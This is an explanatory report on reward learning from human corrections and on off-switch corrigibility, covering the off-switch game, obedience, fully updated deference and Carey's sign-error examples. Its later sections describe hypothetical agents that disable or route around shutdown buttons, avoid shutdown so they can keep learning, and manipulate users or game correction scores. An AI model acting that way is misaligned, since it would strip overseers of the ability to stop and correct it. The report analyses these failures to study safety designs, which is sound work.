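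### Questions that take less effort to answer

A person who struggled to demonstrate something once may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions*, an October 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, has the robot show two paths and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its inferences about the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It then picks the pair whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so the paths tend to differ in those.

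In 20 simulated settings, this robot's reward averaged 13.0% higher than a standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a kitchen where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and a sentence naming the neglected feature each improved the result, and using both improved it more. People rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8, while a separate group who had guided the Franka arm rated theirs at 31.7, but overall workload was not significantly lower.

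The robot in this study received a correct list of neglected features, as in the Franka experiment, so the result does not show the effect of detection errors. A robot that wrongly marks a feature as neglected throws away sound information about it. Naming a feature can also narrow people's answers too much. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, simulated people who attended solely to that feature helped at first, but the reward later declined. Their answers taught the robot about distance to the laptop but not how to trade it off against keeping the cup upright. One of the human participants was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

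### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Feature traces work less well when objects are close together. Suppose the arm is above a laptop, with a cup 10 cm to its left. If a person pulls the arm 30 cm towards herself, its horizontal distance from the laptop grows from 0 to 30 cm, and its distance from the cup grows from 10 to about 32 cm. The robot can't tell from this whether she cares about the laptop, the cup or that part of the table. If she instead slides the laptop 30 cm towards herself and leaves the arm where it is, only the distance to the laptop changes.

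Ngui and colleagues built a method called FERRET on this idea in October 2026. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion stays fixed, the robot's speed, posture and path length cannot explain why it became acceptable. They collect the edits in extended reality, where a virtual arm can't break anything and a user can swap an empty cup for a full one.

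Their relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. The same small network scores every object, and the objects with the highest scores largely determine the feature's value. Because positions are relative, moving a laptop to the left is equivalent to moving the hand to the right, so the model can learn from both kinds of correction.

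Ngui and colleagues compared this model with FERL and with two networks that infer the relations between objects. They placed a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach each model to avoid only the laptop. No model learned the distinction from corrections to the robot, and all predicted a high cost around the place where the two objects had stood. The relational model learned a feature close to the true one from edits that moved the laptop. FERL still could not connect the feature to the laptop, and the other two networks marked too wide an area as costly.

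The result applies to a laptop that stays in one place while someone corrects the robot. In the 2022 experiments, FERL learned a laptop feature that worked in new locations because the expert had recorded traces with the laptop in several positions. Edits provide that variety in one session. A person can also use them to express preferences that can't be shown by moving the arm, such as keeping two objects on the table apart.

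The evidence for FERRET is still preliminary. Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves and set the objects' types and attributes by hand. Nobody has yet shown that other people would make equally informative edits, or know when to move the laptop and when to move the arm. The hand-written attributes also limit what the robot can learn. It could learn to avoid fragile things, but not things of sentimental value unless somebody had added that attribute.

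### Features proposed by language models

A language model could write a much longer list of attributes than a robot's designer would. For a robot carrying coffee past a person with a laptop, the list would probably include the laptop, the person and the tilt of the cup. This would fill many of the gaps described so far, including the first robots' lack of an attribute for distance to people.

Merker and colleagues use a language model for a more limited purpose. They gave GPT-5.2 a description of the coffee task and asked it about eight features, one at a time. Four were relevant, and the others were distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. They told the model to accept a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly have a clearly bad result, and to reject it when in doubt. With this filter, the robot still learned at least as well as robots that asked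 about random features.

The simulated people in that test gave the four distractors no weight, so the experiment could not show what happens when the filter removes something a person cares about. Yet corrections are most useful for unusual preferences. For example, if someone painting a still life doesn't want the arm near the apple in it, the filter removes the one feature that would explain her push. The follow-up only pulls the weight of a probably irrelevant feature towards zero, so enough contrary answers could still raise it. But the robot chooses its questions to reduce uncertainty, and it would be nearly certain about the apple, so it would seldom ask about it.

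If a language model wrote the list instead of filtering it, the list could still reflect only the task description and what the robot's sensors detect. If neither includes the child under the table, the list probably won't either. The robot also needs a way to measure each item on the list. Distance to an object is easy to compute, but "fragile" or "comfortable" needs a function that turns sensor readings into a number, and somebody has to teach or check that function. A longer list also makes the remaining gaps harder to notice, as does any richer objective space.

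A more promising approach would be to use the language model after the robot fails to explain a correction. The robot could describe the scene and the push to the model, ask for a few possible reasons, and show the person the most plausible ones before changing any weight. If she picks one that the robot cannot measure, she could use traces or edits to teach the robot to measure it. Neither of Merker and colleagues' studies tests this approach, and its success would depend on how often the suggestions include the true reason. If they don't, she could answer "none of these", and the robot would know that its list is incomplete without inferring this from the force of her push.

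## Does doubt about its objective space make an agent defer to people?

An agent that makes its own plans may work around a built-in reflex to yield, so it would be safer if its own objective gave it a reason to defer. Deferring here means following a person's instruction even when the agent estimates that another action would be better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about what people want can provide such a reason.

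In their game, a robot is considering an action and doesn't know how much it is worth to a person, who does know. The robot tries to maximise her utility. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

### The game in numbers

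Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person judges it wrongly with probability ε. The expected values are

acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
deferring: 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

Deferring is worth 10(1 − p − ε) more than acting, so the robot should defer exactly when the person's error rate, ε, is lower than its own, 1 − p. At p = 0.99, deferring is better only if she errs in fewer than 1% of cases.

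Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about the action. They also show that the robot strictly prefers to defer whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because a rational person blocks only bad actions. If she pressed the off switch at random, deferring would never beat the robot's own best choice.

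People do make mistakes, and some make a lot of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's true value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on that value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

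The tolerated error rate also depends on the stakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula that allows unequal gains and losses. If the bad outcome in the example loses 100 instead of 10, a robot with p = 0.99 should defer to anyone who errs in fewer than about 9% of cases. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. An AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice has one of 40.5. But if her answers mislead the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking, because a good booking gains 45 on average and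 a bad one loses only 5, which makes wrongly cancelling much worse than wrongly booking.

### The effect of doubting the objective space

A robot normally calculates p on the assumption that its objective space contains the right objective. Suppose it has arrived at 0.99 in this way, but then gives 30% weight to the possibility that the space is wrong. If it is wrong, the robot has no idea whether the action is good, so it assumes even odds:

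p = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.843

The tolerated error rate rises from 1% to 15.7%. The same change affects how the robot interprets an objection and how much effort it should put into asking.

| | Space assumed right, p = 0.99 | 30% doubt, p = 0.843 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest human error rate at which deferring is still better | 1% | 15.7% |
| Probability that an objection is mistaken, if the person errs 5% of the time | 84% | 22% |
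| Most the robot should pay for a perfectly reliable answer | 0.1 | 1.57 |

The middle row shows why a confident robot resists. If a person who errs 5% of the time presses the switch, a robot with p = 0.99 concludes that she has probably made a mistake, while a robot with 30% doubt concludes that she is probably right.

The 30% weight on a wrong space could come from the confidence estimate, if the calibration curves show a 70% probability that the robot's objective space explains a correction. The even odds that an action turns out well when the space is wrong are harder to justify, because the robot knows nothing about the missing objective. If it assumed that 90% of its actions would turn out well even with a wrong space, p would be 0.963, and it would tolerate an error rate of only 3.7%.

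Uncertainty about which objective in the space is correct can't replace doubt about the space itself. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's taste in risotto from noisy comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. They find that the robot must be uncertain about the person's utility to leave its off switch alone. If the person also cared about salt, these comparisons could make the robot more certain, and so less willing to defer, without teaching it anything about salt.

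A designer can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it defer more readily but lowered its value to the person. This drop was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Two explanations of a low β

The off-switch game and the confidence estimate both use β, and they seem to give it opposite implications. In the game, β describes the person. If she is noisily rational, she makes the wrong decision about an action worth ±10 with probability 1/(1 + exp(10β)), and deferring is better than acting when

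10β > ln(p / (1 − p)).

(Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity.) At p = 0.99, the robot defers only if β is above 0.46. A robot that estimated a low β and put it into this formula would therefore stop deferring. Yet Bobu and colleagues treat a low β under every objective as a sign that the robot's objective space is wrong. Evidence that the space is wrong lowers p and is a reason to defer.

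The numerical example below shows the conflict by combining the two lines of research in a way that neither the off-switch papers nor Bobu and colleagues do. A robot has received several corrections with a low β and considers two explanations. Either its objective space is wrong and the person is reliable, or the space is right and she is unreliable.

| Explanation of the low β | p | ε | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
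|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective space is wrong | 0.5 | 1% | 0 | 4.9 |
| The person is unreliable | 0.99 | 20% | 9.8 | 7.9 |

The robot should defer if it assigns a probability above 28% to the wrong-space explanation, and act if the probability is lower. It can't get this probability from β, since both explanations predict a low value. The probability depends on the robot's prior, because behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

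An agent needs less doubt about its objective space to justify deferring when a bad outcome would do more harm. If the loss from a bad outcome is 100 instead of 10, a 2.3% chance that the space is wrong is enough to make deferring better. Designers therefore have a reason to favour deference when the possible harm is large, even if most unexplained corrections come from clumsiness. This reasoning doesn't hold if a mistaken stop could be just as harmful.

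Two existing methods respond to a low β in opposite ways. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm learns less from the person, while Zurek and colleagues' shared-control robot hands control to the operator. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator doing a familiar task could look like someone starting a new one. Handing over control is still a sensible default in shared control, because the operator is already steering and loses only the robot's help. But a self-driving car that handed control to a toddler when β was low would be dangerous.

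Neth raises a related problem about the agent's prior. In the hotel example, an assistant that is confident in its prior treats Alice's refusal as a probable mistake. Neth points out that this is reasonable if the prior is reasonable, but that designers would then have to specify a suitable prior. The off-switch game was attractive because they wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. A robot can update its beliefs after every correction and still obey none of them. When 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, the assistant loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

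Information from outside the correction may help to separate the explanations. If the same person has corrected height and tilt efficiently all week, a sudden low β suggests a missing feature. If a toddler has just walked into the room, the low β suggests an accident. A robot could record how reliably each person corrects the features it knows, and use that to set ε before it interprets an unexplained push. This assumes that people correct new features about as reliably as familiar ones.

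### Obedience and value

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a wrong objective space and an unreliable person separately. In each round of their model, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot estimates her weights θ from all her orders so far, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order.

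A robot can do better than a blindly obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys, because the two act identically whenever it obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model and the optimal policy never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns the person's preference weights, it ends up following her orders only when they are the best available. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains from autonomy, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are noisier evidence.

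These results assume that the robot has the right features. If it doesn't, there are orders it will never follow. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). With weights θ₁ and θ₂, their scores are −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The last action is best if the weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less, so the middle action never scores higher than both of the others. Suppose a person orders the middle action because the other two would wake a sleeping baby, and the robot has no feature for noise. The robot will not follow the order, however often she repeats it.

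This order is a clear case of an unexplained correction, because under the noisily rational model no weights give it a probability above one in three, the same as if the person had chosen at random. A robot that only maximises its estimated objective therefore disobeys the orders that should make it doubt its objective space.

Milli and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulation. In each round the robot had 10 actions, each with 10 features, and they drew the features and the person's weights at random from standard normal distributions. They set β to 2, which corresponds to 0.5 in the convention used in the rest of this report, because their β measures randomness. Robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the correct set, but still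 did better than a blindly obedient one.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give a robot too many features rather than too few. With more features, more orders are best under some weighting of those features, so the robot has fewer reasons to refuse. But as with any richer objective space, this also makes it harder for the robot to detect that something is missing.

How the robot estimates the weights also matters. The theoretically optimal robot averages over its beliefs, and a strong prior can lead it to reject even a person's first order. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the person's orders most probable, follows any first order that is best under some weighting. A wrong value of β only rescales this robot's weights, so it doesn't change what the robot does, but it can change what the optimal robot does. The simpler estimate is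 therefore safer when the model may be wrong.

### Ten rounds of obedience

Milli and colleagues use this property to test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders without question. It then fits the weights to each order alone and checks whether it would have followed that order had it come first. A robot with adequate features should almost always pass this check. If it fails too often, it concludes that its objective space is wrong and stays obedient. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate.

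In simulation, robots with missing features earned more with the test than without it, and robots with adequate features did equally well either way. The test is simple and, unlike the calibration curves for physical pushes, doesn't require recorded examples of unexplained corrections.

However, the check can miss a lot in the simulation. If the robot has one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so eight of the ten possible orders would fail the check. With nine features, ten randomly drawn actions are the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and every corner is best under some weighting. If the robot lacked one of the ten features, every order would therefore pass, however much the person cared about that feature. The check's ability to detect a missing feature depends on the number of features relative to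 the number of actions, so it would work better for a robot that chose among thousands of actions.

An unreliable person can also make the test indicate a missing feature when none is missing. Suppose the robot's only feature is the only one that matters, but the person gives orders at random. On average, 80% of her orders fail the check, and the robot commits itself to obeying her. Unexplained orders can result from a flaw in the robot's features or from the person's errors, and the test attributes them to the robot. Milli and colleagues defend this policy for the present. They expect robots to eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but want them to err on the side of obedience while their models of people are poor.

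### When the agent knows things the person does not

So far, the person has known exactly what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study the case where she and the agent each see only part of the situation. In their main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some files. The person knows which of two operating system versions she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

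| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Under this policy, which is the best one, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and has the same payoffs as the assistant.

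Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to ask if it knows everything the person knows. Neither condition would hold for a capable agent whose objective space is missing a feature. The person knows what she cares about, but the agent may know far more about the consequences of its actions. Admitting that its objective space is wrong would therefore not by itself make deferring the best policy.

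Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so she is better off but has less oversight. If the assistant can send her messages that convey everything it knows, it can always defer. But if its vocabulary is limited, adding a single message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does.

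In these examples, bypassing the person doesn't harm her, because both sides know the payoffs. An agent with a wrong objective space could follow the same reasoning with the wrong payoffs, and she would have fewer chances to stop it.

### Repeated games and other sources of information

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes other assumptions of the game. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot shares a person's objective but has to learn it from her. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. A robot that maximises her utility would instead do nothing for a round and then propose the other action, since shutting down would forfeit the remaining 99 rounds. The problem disappears if she can also answer "wait", because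 the robot then knows that an order to shut down means she wants neither action.

A robot that asked before picking up every mug would be safe but practically useless, so the best policy is to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Doubt about the objective space makes the answer more valuable. In the earlier example, its value rose from 0.1 to 1.57. Agents that fail to defer in these repeated games usually pause or wait for more information. They rarely go ahead with the action the person has just rejected, though this is not guaranteed.

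When there are several agents, waiting can have a further disadvantage, because another agent may act first. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer when other agents are present.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on which sources of information the agent has, as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control*, citing Carey's earlier counterexamples, that an inaccurate prior can also make such an agent ignore instructions.

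How useful obedience is also depends on how good the instructions are. Carey and Everitt call a person vigilant if she asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it, given what she knows. They prove that an agent benefits her on average if it obeys shutdown requests, keeps her vigilant and makes sure that stopping it does no harm on average. Without the last condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that she would never want to stop it.

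Other designs don't rely on doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate objective that outranks the task, and proves that such an agent defers in a single round of the partially observable game. Thornley proposes giving an agent incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, and *The Veto Variable* also discusses this proposal. Neither agent would have to work out what a low β means before stopping. But an agent that always puts deference first would also stop for the toddler in the car, so its designers would still have to decide who gets a switch.

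## Does that deference survive errors in the agent's own model?

The off-switch results assume that the agent reasons correctly from a sound prior about what people want. Carey (2017) asks in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* what happens when the programmers have made a mistake. People need an off switch mainly in such cases, so an agent that obeys it only when its model is right gives them little protection.

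Carey judges agents by four requirements taken from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent should:

- have an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button
- have no incentive to prevent the press
- have no incentive to press the button itself
- have an incentive to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, includes a fifth condition, that the agent otherwise pursues its normal goal. This excludes agents that are safe only because they do nothing.

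The confidence estimate was not designed to meet these requirements and meets few of them by itself. The table shows how they apply to the robot arm and to a hypothetical agent that uses the same estimate but can foresee corrections and plan around them.

| Requirement | Robot arm that estimates β | Agent that plans around corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told | Only with an added rule, since a low β just makes it learn less | Only with an added rule |
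| Doesn't prevent the press | Met, because its planner doesn't consider what people will do | Not met if stopping costs it reward |
| Doesn't press the button itself | Met, because stopping earns it nothing | Usually met, but an agent with enough doubt might prefer to stop |
| Doesn't create agents that ignore shutdown | Met, because it can't create agents | Not met, because β has no bearing on what it builds |

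The arm does well mostly because it is simple. Its planner compares paths for a cup, and no path includes hiding the button.

Researchers disagree about the third requirement, which bans an agent from causing shutdown requests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this ban because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. On that view, an agent that stops because it doubts its whole objective space is behaving well.

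### A sign error

In Carey's simplest game, a person orders one of two actions, a or a′, and the robot decides which to take. Action a′ is always worth 1 to her. Action a is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the value of a as 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of a | 2 | −50 |
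| Value of a according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Value of a′ | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot prefers a in both columns, so it takes a whatever she orders. There is a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case she loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. The best she can achieve is about −1.05, whereas a robot that followed orders would give her 1.5.

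In line with the theory, the robot is uncertain about θ and tries to learn it from her, but none of the values of θ it considers possible makes a′ the better action. The theorem that a learning robot never does worse on average than an obedient one assumes that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, and further orders don't correct this robot's beliefs.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the person can use after the robot has chosen a but before the damage is done. Shutting down is worth 0. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, the faulty one ignores her, because it expects 28 from continuing, the average of 2 and 54. If the programmers hard-code it to obey, she can always order a′ and shut down any robot that takes a instead. She then gets 1 from the nine healthy robots in ten and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. (She would get 1.45 if she also ordered a, and let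 it go ahead, whenever θ was 0.)

The hard-coded button stops working once the robot can go around the place where the button takes effect. The faulty robot knows that people sometimes make mistakes and that she might stop it by accident, so it takes the detour, and the average is negative again.

Two obvious repairs also fail. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes robots that work correctly shut down too, so nobody gains anything. The second, utility indifference, gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. Small differences in reward then determine whether it avoids the button. If the detour gives it slightly less reward than the direct route, it passes the button and she can stop it. If the detour gives it slightly more, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour and she loses 50.

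### Would a confidence estimate catch the error?

Carey doesn't test a confidence estimate, but the game is simple enough to work out what one would do. The robots assume that people order the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise choose at random. At an error rate of 1%, the faulty robot assigns a probability of 0.5% to an order for a′ under both values of θ, so neither value explains the correction. A healthy robot assigns the same order a probability of 99.5% when θ is 1. The confidence estimate's warning would therefore appear almost only in the faulty robot, and just when its preferred action is disastrous.

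Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that its reward function is wrong, and assumes that both orders are equally likely if it is. After one order for a′, the probability rises to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 92%.

The robot now has strong evidence of the error but could still go ahead. It can't tell what a is worth if its reward function is wrong, so suppose it values both actions at 0 in that case. If the reward function is right, which has a probability of 8%, it values a at 28 on average and a′ at 1. The expected values are then about 2.3 for a and 0.08 for a′. The sign error has inflated the reward for continuing so much that a has the higher expected value even though the reward function is probably wrong.

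Detecting the error therefore has to trigger a separate rule, such as stopping whenever the reward function is more likely wrong than right. If m is the share of dangerous cases that the rule misses, and there are no false alarms, the game is worth

1.45 − 2.5m.

This is positive as long as the rule catches more than 42% of the dangerous cases, so an imperfect estimate would be useful here. If the possible loss were 500 instead of 50, the rule would have to catch more than 94%.

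The calculation changes if the estimate is wrong too. Suppose the programmers made the sign error in the robot's planner but not in the part that learns. An order for a′ then fits θ = 1 perfectly, so β is high and the robot learns the right value of θ, but its planner still values a at 54. The estimate misses every dangerous case, and the person is back to −1.05. Carey's example of a robot that merges two actions into one defeats the obedience test in a similar way.

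Carey objects more broadly that realistic systems need many approximations, and the theorems apply only if the programmers get all the important ones right. The confidence estimate adds several more: the features, the model of effort, the calibration data and the threshold. An independent team could build and test the estimate separately from the rest of the robot, which would make a shared error less likely. However, the standard version computes β from the same features that the robot plans with.

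### Deferring only in order to learn

Even without a bug, an agent that defers in order to learn has less reason to defer as it learns more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, is its best-known defender.

Suppose an agent thinks three goals are equally likely to be what people want. It starts pursuing the first and sees somebody reach for the off switch, which rules that goal out. It then gives the other two a probability of 50% each, and no single plan serves both well. The numbers below are invented.

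| Option | Value if goal 2 is right | Value if goal 3 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue goal 2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pursue goal 3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 95 | 95 | 95 |

With only the first three options, the agent shuts down because people know which goal is right, even though they are less capable than it is. The last option removes their advantage, because the agent learns what they know and acts on it with its greater ability. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain.

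This is harmless if the agent ends up with the right goal, but if people could rely on that, they wouldn't need the off switch. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example of an agent that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only of their favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and carries on with red paperclips, because it was never uncertain about whether people wanted paperclips at all.

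### A permanent reserve of doubt

Designers could require an agent to keep, say, a 30% probability that none of the objectives it considers is right, whatever it observes. The agent would then never be fully updated, so it might seem to escape this argument.

Arbital answers that an agent averages over any doubt it cannot resolve and then acts as if it had a fixed objective. Suppose the agent has no idea which actions are good if its objective space is wrong, so it gives them all the same value in that case. The 30% chance that the space is wrong then adds the same amount to every option, and the other 70% determines the ranking exactly as before.

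The reserve can still support deference if the agent believes that a person's decision is evidence about the objective the agent is missing. The same belief made doubt useful in the off-switch game. But the agent can learn to predict her decisions. In the earlier example, a perfectly reliable answer was worth 1.57 to an agent that was 84.3% sure of its action. If the agent is 99.9% sure that she would approve, her answer is worth 0.01, which would almost never justify interrupting her.

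The agent doesn't have to understand her reasons to reach 99.9%. If it learns that she always stops the arm within 20 cm of her body, it has in effect learned the missing feature. Permanent doubt therefore supports deference only while the agent still fails to predict some of her decisions. For a household robot, that could be a very long time. Permanent doubt is less reassuring for an agent that predicts people well in familiar situations and then meets an unfamiliar one, where it may be just as confident but much less accurate.

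People want an agent that accepts that its reasoning may still be wrong after it has taken their objection into account. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the one where he dies. Whichever city he settles on, he then has a reason to choose the other. An agent that expected all its conclusions about its goal to be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down, would have similarly structured beliefs. Nobody has turned this into a working design. Ordinary Bayesian agents don't reason this way, because after updating on the evidence they expect their new plan to be a good one.

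### Replies from the defenders

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", replied to the argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He mainly objected that the paperclip agent is certain of something false, which could only happen if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. He said an agent with a broad prior would remain uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain.

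Russell also pointed out that staying on to gather information is itself an action. People may object if it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, so the agent should propose it and wait unless the action is guaranteed to be harmless. This is a good answer when the agent can represent the reason for the objection. An agent without a concept of railway lines would consider its plan harmless and would not ask.

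Another reply is that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the value, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. That is surely right, but a missing feature can lead to much larger losses. Suppose the feature has a weight of only 0.1, and a capable agent finds a way to gain one unit of something it measures by giving up 100 units of the missing feature. The person gains 1 unit of value and loses 10. The same omission would hardly matter for a robot arm that can only choose between slightly different paths.

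Russell and Yudkowsky agree that learning people's values is more practical than writing them down. Russell compared learning them to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted this as progress towards an agent that nobody would need to stop, but not towards one that people could stop if the learning rule was wrong. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly argues that uncertainty lets people correct an agent's beliefs about its objective, but not the rule by which it forms those beliefs.

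The debate was about whether an agent could form a model of people that no evidence would correct. The earlier results on missing features show that this can happen even with small robots. An agent that estimates β improves on the agents in this debate because designers can use the estimate to trigger a stop, but the agent's own objective still doesn't favor having that trigger.

### Incentives to influence corrections

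An agent could also try to change the evidence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes learning values from experience as selecting one's future values. An agent that already cares about something may therefore have a motive to influence what it learns.

Bobu and colleagues' robot has no such incentive, because β affects how much it learns but isn't part of the objective it optimises. The risk arises if designers train a more capable agent by scoring how well it explains corrections. Suppose people correct an agent ten times a day and its objective explains six of those corrections, a score of 60%. If it also tilts the cup 30 times on purpose, and people straighten it each time, it can explain 36 of 40 corrections. Its score rises to 90%, although it has learned nothing about the four it couldn't explain. It could also work mostly when nobody is watching, or stay away from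 the people whose corrections are hardest to explain.

Similar behaviour can arise without a score. If a low β makes the agent stop, and stopping reduces its reward, an agent that plans ahead will prefer situations in which people don't give unexplained corrections. The same incentive leads Carey's robot to go around the button.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses "feedback gaming" to describe a language model manipulating users into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting them. Similarly, Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a system trained to predict the results of an agent's actions can improve its accuracy by steering the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes making two predictors compete to be more accurate than each other, so that neither gains from influencing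 which action the agent chooses.

In an example from Carey and Everitt, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It shuts down whenever she would benefit from that, so checking only whether it stops at the right times would not reveal the manipulation. But if she changed her mind and just wanted the chatbot to obey her, her utility would be −1, instead of the 0 she would get from a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent must obey shutdown requests and keep her vigilant to protect her against all such changes that don't make her less vigilant.

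### Designs that don't rely on inference

Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, and the rest of the system should have a small incentive to keep it and none to remove, damage or ignore it. These properties should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one. Verifying the module is probably easier than getting the incentives right, since an agent in the games can leave a working button intact and still avoid it.

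Causal indifference addresses some of the problems with utility indifference. A utility-indifferent agent plans as though nobody will press the button, so it may let the button decay or build helpers that ignore it. A causally indifferent agent prepares for both outcomes but plans as though it couldn't affect which one occurs. According to Carey and Everitt, it therefore avoids building disobedient helpers, but still has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

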